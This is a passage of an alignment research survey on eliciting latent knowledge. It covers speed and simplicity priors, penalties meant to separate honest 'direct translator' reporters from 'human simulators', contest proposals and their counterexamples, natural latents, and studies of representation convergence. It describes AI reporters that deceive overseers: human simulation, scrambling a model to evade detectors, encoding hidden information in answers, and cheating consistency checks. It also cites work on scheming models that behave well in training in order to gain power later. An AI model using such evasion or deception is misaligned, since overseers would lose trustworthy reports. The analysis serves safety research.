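| 0.005 | 6,000 | 10,050 | Human simulator |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 10,100 | Direct translator |
| 0.1 | 101,000 | 11,000 | Direct translator |

The switch is abrupt because every bit of penalty halves a reporter's weight. At a penalty rate of 0.009, the simulator outweighs the translator by 2⁹⁰ to 1, but at 0.0092 the translator outweighs the simulator by 2¹⁰⁸ to 1.

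Many theoretical speed priors penalize running time much less. Measures in the style of the computer scientist Leonid Levin add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as Demski's measure of a question's difficulty does. The simulator's million operations then add 19.9 bits and the translator's ten thousand add 13.3. This 6.6-bit advantage offsets little of the translator's 9,000-bit disadvantage in length. The simulator would have to run 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as the translator to offset all of it, so a logarithmic speed prior gives nearly the same answer as a simplicity prior.

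If the translator needs ten million operations because the predictor is huge, it is both longer and slower than the simulator, and raising λ only puts it further behind. Shortcuts for the simulator can also keep a higher λ from helping the translator. If 2,000 extra bits of well-chosen shortcuts cut the simulator's running time to ten thousand operations, it would match the translator's speed at less than a third of its length.

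### Hubinger's doubts about speed priors

Hubinger considered both sides in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) and was more skeptical than Christiano and colleagues. "Speed prior" refers to a family of priors. For a program, speed can mean the average number of steps over some set of inputs or the largest number on any input. For a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, it can mean the total number of gates or the depth, the length of the longest path from input to output.

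Whether the limit applies to average or maximum computation time matters. A survey of these arguments, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), describes Paul Colognese's point about programs that deceive their makers. A cap on the maximum leaves a program plenty of spare time on every input easier than the hardest one, and it can use that time for anything. Penalizing the average discourages extra computation on every input. The same holds for reporters, since a cap that allows enough time for the hardest question would let a human simulator run freely on the rest.

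Hubinger's main objection is that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, which stores the training answers and does no reasoning. Suppose the illustration also included a lookup table with a million bits of stored answers that took twenty operations to find the right one. It would score better than the translator if each operation counted as more than about 99 bits. The translator therefore scores best only when an operation counts as between 0.009 and 99 bits. This range is wide, but it exists only because the translator is fairly short. A translator of more than about 990,000 bits would always score worse than either the lookup table or the human simulator, however many bits an operation counted as.

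A speed prior needs a substantial simplicity term to rule out lookup tables, but that term again penalizes the translator for being long. Hubinger found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none worked without a simplicity term. None fully solves the problem in the worst case, where the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator.

Someone also has to choose how heavily to penalize length relative to running time. Running time alone doesn't give a usable prior over programs, because the probabilities have to sum to one and too many programs are equally fast. Adding a length term fixes this but makes λ a free parameter, and in the illustration a small error in λ near 0.009 reverses the result. Hubinger avoids this by penalizing circuit size. The number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so counting gates penalizes length and computation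 together, with no parameter to tune. It is unknown whether the resulting balance would favor the translator, and Hubinger had no strong reason to think either way.

A preference for speed can also damage generalization. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict balls bouncing in a box, where nearly every collision during training is between close neighbors. The simplest rule checks every pair of balls. A faster one checks only neighbors, fits the training data just as well, and fails once the balls start to mix. Hubinger acknowledges that more varied data would expose the shortcut. In the vault example, a fast reporter might similarly check the forecast video for a diamond-shaped patch and a few signs of clumsy tampering. This requires neither a translation nor a model of a person, but when the tampering is undetectable, it gives the same wrong answer as the human simulator.

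The only experimental evidence in Hubinger's case is double descent. As researchers train larger networks on the same data, performance on new examples first improves, then worsens until the network is just big enough to fit the training set perfectly, and then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is the one that generalizes worst.

Hubinger himself replies that the objection from double descent applies to a network's total size but not to its depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth need not hurt performance. A commenter argued that double descent is not evidence about speed at all, because the standard experiments vary width, and networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has pointed out that current large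 models don't fit their training data perfectly anyway. Double descent is therefore a reason to avoid penalizing total size, but only weak evidence against penalizing depth.

The choice of prior may also depend on what a model has to predict. The laws of quantum mechanics are short but extremely slow to simulate, which suggests that a simplicity prior suits physics better than a prior that favors fast computation. But animals evolved under pressure to save energy, and the human brain has a lot of memory but performs sequential steps slowly, so a prior that favors fast computation might be good at modeling people. These considerations matter less if the designer penalizes only the reporter for computation time, because the predictor can then be slow without penalty.

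A last difficulty arises if the reporter itself searches for a good way of answering. The fastest search looks for an algorithm that is easy to find, usually one that is short to specify, rather than the fastest algorithm. A speed prior over reporters can thus lead to a simplicity prior within the reporter's own search, which may favor the human simulator. Hubinger notes that simplicity priors have a similar weakness, since the simplest search may not measure simplicity in the same way as the prior that selected it. On balance, Hubinger expected more bias toward speed to make systems safer, though possibly less capable.

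### Charging for late information

Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty that depends on which parts of the predictor the reporter reads. The predictor computes its variables in sequence, ending with the forecast video. The human simulator needs the video, but the translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The penalty increases with all the computation that went into the activations the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation didn't count, it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work. The effect is similar to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the outputs that branch off early.

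In the example of the thief whose fake screen later rips, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will be visible on camera, since a person's answer depends on that.

The counterexample relies on the penalty favoring a reporter that stops as soon as it has adequate grounds for an answer. An honest reporter would output "yes" once it had grounds for concluding that the diamond is in the room. A reporter can stop sooner if it also outputs "yes" once it has grounds for concluding that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room. In the training set, people believe the diamond is there exactly when it is, so the extra rule never makes an answer wrong and sometimes saves time. In the counterexample, a skilled thief first rigs the camera so that it will always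 show a diamond, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can notice. When the thief rigs the camera, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no human will see one. The reporter stops there and outputs that the diamond is safe.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize contest proposed other limits on what the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses a small set of activations for each question, the same counterexample applies, because determining what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining the truth. Giving the reporter a fixed set fails if the predictor has no fixed place for each fact. For example, the predictor might store facts as a list of sentences whose order depends on which it inferred first. Another proposal was to train many reporters on random subsets, in the hope that some would get enough activations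 to translate but not enough to simulate. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, because nearly every subset that allows translation would then allow simulation too.

### Generic and inconsistent reporters

Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors doesn't rule out a human simulator that carries a copy of a simple predictor and answers nonsense when attached to any other. Also penalizing computation time doesn't fix this, because the simulator doesn't have to compare the whole predictor with its copy before each answer. One random spot check per question takes almost no computation and is enough to spoil its performance with other predictors.

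The method of counting predictors creates another loophole. Christiano and colleagues estimate the number by using gradient descent to look for a smaller predictor that still gives plausible answers with the same reporter. The penalty covers the reporter's own parameters and whatever the search removes from the predictor. But a simulator could store only the predictor's size and answer nonsense for anything smaller. The search would then find nothing to remove, so the simulator would escape that part of the penalty without containing any information about how the predictor works.

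A more promising idea is to compare answers across many inputs. A human simulator treats each video separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing, so its answers may be inconsistent with one another. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a vault stops a thief from taking a diamond 1% of the time, and in another 1% of cases tampering makes the diamond look safe. Some property of the vault's actions, X, looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, while people still assign 1%.

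When X is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees this thinks of two equally unlikely explanations, a successful defense and tampering, and gives each about even odds. Across all cases with X, the human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25%, a safe diamond in about 25%, and both in well under 1%. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two were independent. The strong negative correlation in the simulator's answers is a by-product of human inference, and training can penalize it.

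A dishonest reporter could need a great deal of computation to pass such checks, because it has no access to the other inputs the checker will compare. Complexity theorists study a similar situation, in which a verifier questions two provers who can't communicate. The verifier can confirm far more than it could with one prover, because the two must keep any false answers consistent without seeing each other's questions. If checks across inputs worked as well, answering honestly might take less computation than any other way of passing.

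A reporter could still cheat by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for properties where a telltale correlation is likely, and shifting the answers the other way. To know which way to shift them, it has to know how people's expectations about X are wrong. A model of intermediate size might reveal those errors, so the reporter might not need to run the enormous predictor many times. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, a reporter can repeatedly run a model twice the size of the human's and still take much less time than translation.

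Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They describe their argument that cheating can also be fast as "very far from watertight". They would also accept a reporter that isn't fully honest. If the reporter that needs the least computation contained a direct translator alongside dishonest shortcuts, people might be able to extract the translator. They consider it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better versions of these penalties would achieve that.

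### What the contest added

One group of contest entries rewarded reporters for varying their answers, because a human simulator has to give the same answer whenever the forecast video is the same. A designer could reward answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It determines which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, picks one at random, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary as much as required, but the variation is unrelated to what happened. If human simulation is much shorter and faster than translation, so is this randomized version.

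Many entrants instead tried to reward useful variation in the reporter's answers, for example by training a second AI to guess the predictor's activations from them. A reporter could pass information to the second AI in a code, such as its choice of wording. Removing that choice and requiring the answers to be consistent makes this harder, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers about details that the video doesn't settle. These can include whether anyone has tampered with the camera or, in an extreme case, what is happening on the far side of the moon. The center awarded prizes to proposals that only this stronger counterexample could defeat, because the counterexample also assumes, pessimistically, that such a code takes little computation.

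Other entrants wanted to detect the human model directly. The simulator has to reason much as a person does, so its activations should help predict human behavior. A designer could train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter when those predictions are accurate. Alternatively, the designer could measure how little the reporter has to change to predict people well.

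The center's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers think it plausible that programs can be scrambled so that, given two equally long programs with the same behavior, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. The center argues that if the reporter were scrambled this well, the only way to use it for almost any other task, such as predicting people, would be to run it unchanged. Simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the contest proposals. If the ordinary simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, the scrambled one may be too, and gradient descent under the penalty would then tend to favor it. Detection could still work as a diagnostic tool, because training doesn't reward scrambling if it doesn't use the detector.

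*ELK Proposal*, a separately published entry, uses computation time differently, by making the predictor do part of its computation inside a frozen copy of a human's model. The predictor runs for a while, encodes its state into the human model, lets that model run, and decodes the result. The human model can do some useful work if the encoder gives it an accurate account of what is happening. If the encoder only simulates the human's opinion, the predictor wastes that share of its time and its forecasts get worse. The handoff happens at random moments so that the encoder can't distinguish passing on work from answering a question.

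Hubinger found a counterexample in which the encoder shows the human model feeds from imaginary extra cameras, rendered from the predictor's understanding of the room. With these feeds, the human model would answer correctly throughout training, but some tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too. Leo Gao, another researcher, pointed out that translation probably takes more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating the human takes a fixed amount. A large predictor might therefore do better to simulate the human and use the remaining computation for the forecast. The proposal gives a 90% chance that every simple design of this kind has a counterexample.

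Entrants also proposed training the reporter on a series of better and better human judgments, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. But it might learn to imitate a judge only slightly better than any in the training data, who can still be fooled. Labeling each judgment with its quality prevents this, because the reporter then has to reproduce the mistakes made at each level. The easiest way to do that, however, may be to model how the labels are produced, and such a model could behave badly when asked for a quality that no real process ever produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It conditions the model on the quality of oversight during training and asks for an ideal evaluator's answers when the model is used, which raises the same question about extrapolation.

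### What default training charges for

Ordinary training includes none of these penalties, so it does not reward the tricks that defeat them, such as scrambled code or spot checks of the predictor. Most of the counterexamples also rest on the assumption that simulation is shorter and faster than translation. The amount of computation matters in ordinary training only if gradient descent already favors rules that use less of it.

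In a standard feedforward network, every answer takes about the same number of operations whichever rule the network has learned, so a rule doesn't lower the loss by needing less computation. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another, so a human simulator that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow can't run in full. A simulator that fits incurs no penalty for the layers it uses, unless other computations need them. Some evidence suggests that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, tend to learn shallow algorithms, which would act as a mild penalty on depth.

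Extra computation can also matter indirectly, by leaving less capacity for the main task. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the size of this effect for a different problem, models that behave well in training to gain power later. Such a model has to use some of its reasoning to decide to behave well. If the network can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps, ten extra steps use 0.1% of them. The model's goal could be simpler, but that might reduce the parameters needed by only a millionth of the total, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith guessed that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal, but thought that both effects could be too small to distinguish from random variation. Training may not be sensitive to such small differences, and choices such as when to stop training could matter more.

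A human simulator might use much more than ten extra steps, since it has to simulate a person's reasoning and not just one decision. The extra computation could be a real disadvantage if a single network is learning both to predict and to answer questions and has little spare capacity. The disadvantage would be much smaller if the network has spare capacity or already models human opinion for its forecasts. No one has measured the extra computation for an actual pair of reporters, so the speed argument gives some reason to expect honest answers from default training but no estimate of how often they would occur.

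The order in which a network learns things could matter more than how much computation the trained network needs. One family of contest proposals trained a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, with only small changes from one to the next. The center compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates can preserve honesty while switching to dishonesty takes a large one. When the predictor is simple, translation may well be the easiest way to answer. Switching to human simulation later means adding a whole human model, while keeping the translation up to date takes only a small adjustment.

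The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, different way of forecasting. A model that tracked objects in the Game of Life, for example, might begin to track individual cells as well. Translating the new method takes a new set of rules, even if the method has little influence at first. If those rules are longer than a human simulator, it is easier to add the simulator for the new part and leave the old translation in place. The reporter would then answer honestly about whatever the predictor still represents in the old way and imitate people about the rest.

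## Whether learners converge on the concepts humans use

How long a translation is and how much computation it takes depend on the ontology mismatch, which is the difference between the concepts the predictor reasons in and the concepts humans reason in. If one of the predictor's variables already stands for whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator only has to find that variable. The size of the mismatch in a real network depends on which concepts the network learns when it is trained to predict.

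### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects the mismatch to be small for most things people care about because he thinks many of our concepts are natural abstractions. These are concepts that the structure of the world leads many different learners to adopt.

Wentworth's early statement of the idea, *Alignment By Default* (2020), starts with a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it is labeled "tree", and finding the trees takes a complicated rule. A model can therefore predict well without containing a simple representation of trees. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often do contain one, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. Because this happens across architectures and datasets, Wentworth looks for the explanation in the world rather than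 in any one network design.

His explanation is that most details don't matter at a distance. The position of a molecule inside a tree affects the air around it, but noise wipes out the effect long before it reaches an observer. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarizes the information about a thing that is relevant far away, and if that summary stays much the same whatever distance counts as far away. A system that can't pass every detail from one part of its computation to another benefits from passing the summary instead. The molecular simulation can pass every detail, so it doesn't need the concept of a tree.

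If this is right, the translator can be very short. Picking out one variable among 10¹³ takes about 43 bits. Even with a few hundred more bits to put the variable's value into words, the total would be far less than the 10,000 bits in Christiano's illustration, and less than the 1,000 bits he gave the human simulator.

Wentworth estimated an about 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that he had meant the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, and he raised his estimate for those to at least 85%. He is much less sure that the values themselves are natural. That doubt doesn't affect the vault example, because the location of a diamond is an input.

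One commenter on the post agreed with much of this but thought the shared patterns come from the world and the learner together. Brains and image networks are both biased toward patterns that recur, stay in one place, and are made of smaller patterns close together. Both learn "tree", and neither learns "head or thumb but not any other body part", although a person can form that concept when asked to. On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree, and a network with different biases could have a different list of prominent concepts.

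### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later studied when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's (*Natural Latents*, 2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain these observations with different latent variables, which are quantities that neither of them observes directly.

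A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable Λ′ is *redundant* if each part alone is enough to determine it:

H(Λ′ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ′ | X₂) = 0

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once you know X. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by measuring those in a distant one.

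The main theorem is that a mediating latent Λ determines every redundant latent Λ′. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ, so anything that can be calculated from either one must depend only on Λ. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is as follows. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and Λ′ can be calculated from either one with the same result. Suppose Λ′ could still take two values. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, X₁ would sometimes give the first value while X₂ gave the second, and the two calculations would disagree. They never do, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

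The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

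So if Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, provided that his mediates too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must therefore be readable from either.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short. Bob could store the temperature in encrypted form and still satisfy the theorem. If his latent variable is the raw data in X₁, translating it into Alice's concept takes all the computation that perception requires. The claim that the translation is short still rests on the argument about limited bandwidth, which Wentworth and Lorell present as an intuition rather than a theorem.

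### Honest sensors and perfect tampering

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the SmartVault. Applying their conditions to it, with invented numbers, helps to show how much the theorem could support.

Let the two observable parts be the camera footage and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal half the time, and each sensor is independently wrong 1% of the time. The diamond's location then mediates exactly between the sensors, and either sensor alone leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the location. By the theorem, any other latent that mediates between the sensors determines the location to within 0.16 bits. A predictor that explains why the camera and the scale agree must therefore contain the diamond's location, or something that nearly determines it.

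Now suppose the sensors never err on their own, but a thief sometimes takes the diamond and makes both sensors show that it is still there. The diamond is still present half the time. The table compares the diamond's location with its appearance, meaning whether the sensors show a diamond.

| Share of cases with perfect tampering | Uncertainty about location after reading one sensor (bits) | Theorem's limit for location (bits) | Theorem's limit for appearance (bits) |
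|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0 |

Without perfect tampering, location and appearance always coincide, so both are natural latents and each determines the other. This holds in a training set that people can label correctly from the sensors, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one concept to the other there.

When the thief succeeds in a quarter of cases, the limit for location is useless, because location carries at most one bit of information anyway. Appearance is still a natural latent, because either sensor reveals it and, once you know it, the readings have nothing else in common. So the theorem guarantees that a predictor which explains the readings contains the appearance of a diamond, but not the diamond's location.

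The middle row is easier to misread. The limit of 0.14 bits is an average over all cases, so it is a weaker guarantee about location than it looks. A predictor that represented only the appearance would satisfy it, because it would be right about the location 99% of the time. It would still be wrong whenever the appearance and the location differ, and those are the cases that matter.

A theft can leave other traces, though. For example, the thief's bag gets heavier, a dealer pays for a diamond, or the screen in front of the camera rips the next day. If two such traces each reveal the theft, the diamond's location is a natural latent over them, and a predictor that explains how the traces are related must contain it. This gives some reason to expect a world-state concept in a predictor that forecasts many kinds of observation, but less in one that forecasts only footage from inside the vault.

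The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. If people think theft is very unlikely and the predictor gives it a 50% chance, their predictions about the thief's bag differ. The guarantee then doesn't cover translation between them, even though people would most want a translator in this kind of case.

### Human opinion is a natural concept too

A person's belief about the diamond also leaves many traces, such as what they tell a colleague, whether they call the police, and whether they file an insurance claim. Each trace reveals the belief, and the belief largely explains why the traces agree. By Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, the belief is therefore roughly a natural latent over that person's behavior. If convergence gives the predictor a variable for where the diamond is, it may well also give the predictor one for where people think the diamond is. Pointing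 to either variable takes about 43 bits, so the translator would lose its disadvantage in length without gaining an advantage.

Wentworth wrote in 2020 that any data on what humans want is at best a proxy for their actual values. He considered a network that first learns to predict the world, and so acquires a simple representation of human values, and then trains on human feedback. The feedback might be so noisy that the network does well by using its existing concept of human values as a proxy for the feedback, and never learns the details of how people produced it.

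This approach works only if the data are good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the process behind the labels. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He gave the approach a 10–20% chance of success if the network has a simple representation of values, and about 10% overall.

A commenter argued that a network that predicts very well will also have concepts for what various groups of people *say* about values. If the labels come from what people say, these concepts will fit the labels better than real values do, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where his 10–20% came from. The commenter also suggested temporarily removing these concepts from the network while it trains on feedback, but didn't have much hope that this would work.

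These estimates are about values, so they don't carry over directly to questions about diamonds. People can correctly label many easy cases of the vault, and in those cases the diamond's actual presence fits the labels as well as people's belief about it does. Wentworth hoped that poor labels would make it hard to learn how people produce them, whereas Christiano and colleagues pointed out that every labeling mistake favors the human simulator. Both can be right, because a concept of human opinion helps to predict systematic mistakes but not random ones.

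### Kinds of ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues are not most worried about a predictor that works with atoms where people think of solid objects. They expect that, if this mismatch did arise, human science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up, and suitable penalties could pick out the right translation fairly easily.

A predictor might also reason at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It could forecast society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Facts about individuals would still follow from those principles, but deriving them could take a complicated translation, so training might find the human simulator instead.

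Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches that don't fit on a scale from low-level to high-level concepts. A predictor might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers recognized some structures and computations but not many others. They worried that optimistic accounts of how familiar AI thinking will be "may be lacking in imagination", though they also considered those accounts plausible.

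Natural latents help most with the case of basic physics. If the atoms the predictor tracks explain why two chunks of gas agree, those atoms must determine the temperature, no matter how many there are. The theorem is less useful for a tangle, because the whole tangle may mediate between two observations even though no small part of it does. The translation would then have to start from the whole tangle.

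Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what a correct translation is, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both predict well because their models correspond to reality, so a translation should map the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions can be seen as a partial answer, since they identify some concepts for which a translation must exist.

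Another difficulty, described in Christiano's 2021 post on mismatched world models, is that even a correct translation loses information. If an AI tracks bacteria and a person has only the concept "sick", everything the bacteria do will look, in the person's terms, like random variation in how sick people behave. If the AI's plan involves tiny machines that could easily overpower humans, an honest answer in human concepts might still be that humans are in control.

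Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it probably isn't. He argues that an event people can't understand harms them only through consequences they can understand. For instance, the machines might slightly bias events in human brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. An AI that arranged this, or that could prevent it, must represent the bias toward paperclips, and people can ask about that bias without having a concept of the machines. If he is right, it could be enough for learners to converge on a shared set of fairly ordinary concepts.

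The post also has a variant of the idea that similar states should have similar translations, which gives a test for the right translation *c*. Take a change that people can describe, such as "the camera turned a little to the left". Let f apply the change in the human's model and f′ apply it in the AI's. Changing the AI's state s′ and then translating it should give the same result as translating first and then making the change:

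c(f′(s′)) = f(c(s′))

Learning f′, like measuring similarity, is hard because it depends on the human simulator's mapping. Finding f′ would be much easier if the AI already had variables for cameras and diamonds, so the test would be most practical where natural abstractions had already made the mismatch small.

### Interpretations that only make the labels come out true

A translation can also be wrong without modeling a person. Christiano and colleagues warn that when human concepts are very complicated functions of a predictor's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for.

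The reporter is like a dictionary that assigns each word a pattern in the predictor's activations. Training checks only whether the resulting sentences agree with the labels, and in general many dictionaries make the same sentences true. If "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs, and the other words shift to match, every sentence in the training set can keep its truth value.

More data and a preference for short descriptions rule out nearly all of these accidents. If a predictor has 10¹³ yes-or-no variables that behave like independent coin flips, about nine of them will match any given list of 40 labels by luck, but almost certainly none will match a list of 100. A reporter that combines variables in complicated ways can match more labels by luck, but a description of K bits can fit only roughly K labels this way.

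Natural abstractions don't rule out a dictionary that relies on a real regularity, such as human opinion. If the dictionary maps "the diamond is in the vault" to the predictor's variable for what people will conclude, it matches every correct label in the training set, however many there are. A more contrived reporter could first work out the answer people expect and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. It would formally be translating, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator. So a reporter isn't honest merely because its answers are true under *some* reading of the predictor. Natural abstractions would make the intended reading shorter than a contrived one, but not shorter than a reading based on human opinion.

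### Tests of convergence between networks

Researchers can compare the representations that different networks have learned without settling what those representations mean. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that these representations are converging. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds represent the distances between the same items in increasingly similar ways. They suggest that pictures and text are views of a single world, and that networks trained on either will therefore arrive at similar representations of it.

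Their main measure uses pictures paired with captions. For each pair, it finds the ten pictures closest to that picture in the vision model and the ten captions closest to that caption in the language model, then calculates the share of pairs represented in both lists. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities in one model with that in the other.

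In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone can raise such scores. Networks with more dimensions get higher CKA scores even on unrelated data, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, measured how high the scores still went, and rescaled the real scores accordingly.

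Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

Even the agreement between vision and language models about nearest neighbors is mostly coarse. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so an item's nearest neighbors were often not very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbors for a car were cars in the same pose,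 while the language model's were captions about the same model of car. Two vision models continued to agree with each other as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

Researchers still dispute how much convergence remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations, such as which items are neighbors, from agreement about distances. It finds that relations converge both locally and across the whole collection. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the first paper's evidence for convergence across the whole collection mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor result, since about 88% of the links it counts as shared join an item to its nearest neighbor.

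Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the trend in CKA, because it can penalize larger networks when researchers report only the best-matching layers. When they chose the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

Some of the similarity between networks may come from their design rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks had an average CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming",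 but asks what networks are converging toward.

The coarse agreement is mildly good news for the translator, because it suggests that a predictor is likely to have categories close to our diamond, room and person, which a short dictionary could cover. But the agreement between vision and language models breaks down on finer distinctions, and a real diamond is harder to tell from a good photograph of one than from a car.

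### Agreement about what?

None of these comparisons separates fact from appearance. They use ordinary pictures, in which things mostly are what they look like, and captions that people wrote. Two networks could score perfectly because both represent what is in the scene, or because both represent what a person would say is there.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state might occur whenever a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view and the light is poor. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Correlation with what is in view doesn't settle which. Measures of similarity between networks are also based on correlation, so Landau and Keren argue that these measures can't be used to determine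 what a state represents, or to distinguish a correct representation from an error.

The vault example has the same structure. A variable that is active for both real diamonds and perfect fakes could be a concept of diamonds that is wrongly applied to the fakes, or an accurate concept of what looks like a diamond. Landau and Keren favor theories on which what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The variable is more plausibly about the diamond if the predictor uses it to forecast what the thief can sell, and more plausibly about appearance if the predictor uses it only to forecast footage and what viewers will say. To find out, researchers would have to trace what the variable affects inside the network.

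A better comparison would also need scenes that distinguish the two concepts, such as a vault with its diamond, an empty vault, and an empty vault whose camera shows a diamond. A network that receives only the footage must treat real and perfectly faked footage alike, because they are the same input. A network that also receives the actions that led to the footage could represent the faked scene as similar to the empty vault. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the study of convergence to networks of this kind, which predict how actions change the world and are the existing networks most similar to the SmartVault's predictor. But even these networks could agree perfectly while grouping scenes by appearance, unless some of the test scenes are deceptive.

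## What biases trained networks actually show

A predictor that represents both where the diamond is and where people think it is could support either reporter. The theoretical arguments about which one gradient descent favors assume that it works roughly like a simplicity prior or a speed prior. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on networks small enough to measure in detail and occasionally on language models.

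### Functions that random networks compute

Researchers can measure a network's bias without training it. They set the parameters at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. Functions that many parameter settings produce come up often, and gradient descent may be more likely to reach them too.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis randomly sampled ten billion parameter settings for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. Some functions came up many times. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and if all of them were equally likely, the ten billion networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different functions. From how often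 the functions appeared, the researchers estimated that their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression. They wrote each function as a list of its 128 answers and measured how little repetition the list contained. Every frequent function had low complexity, in line with a general limit from information theory:

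P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

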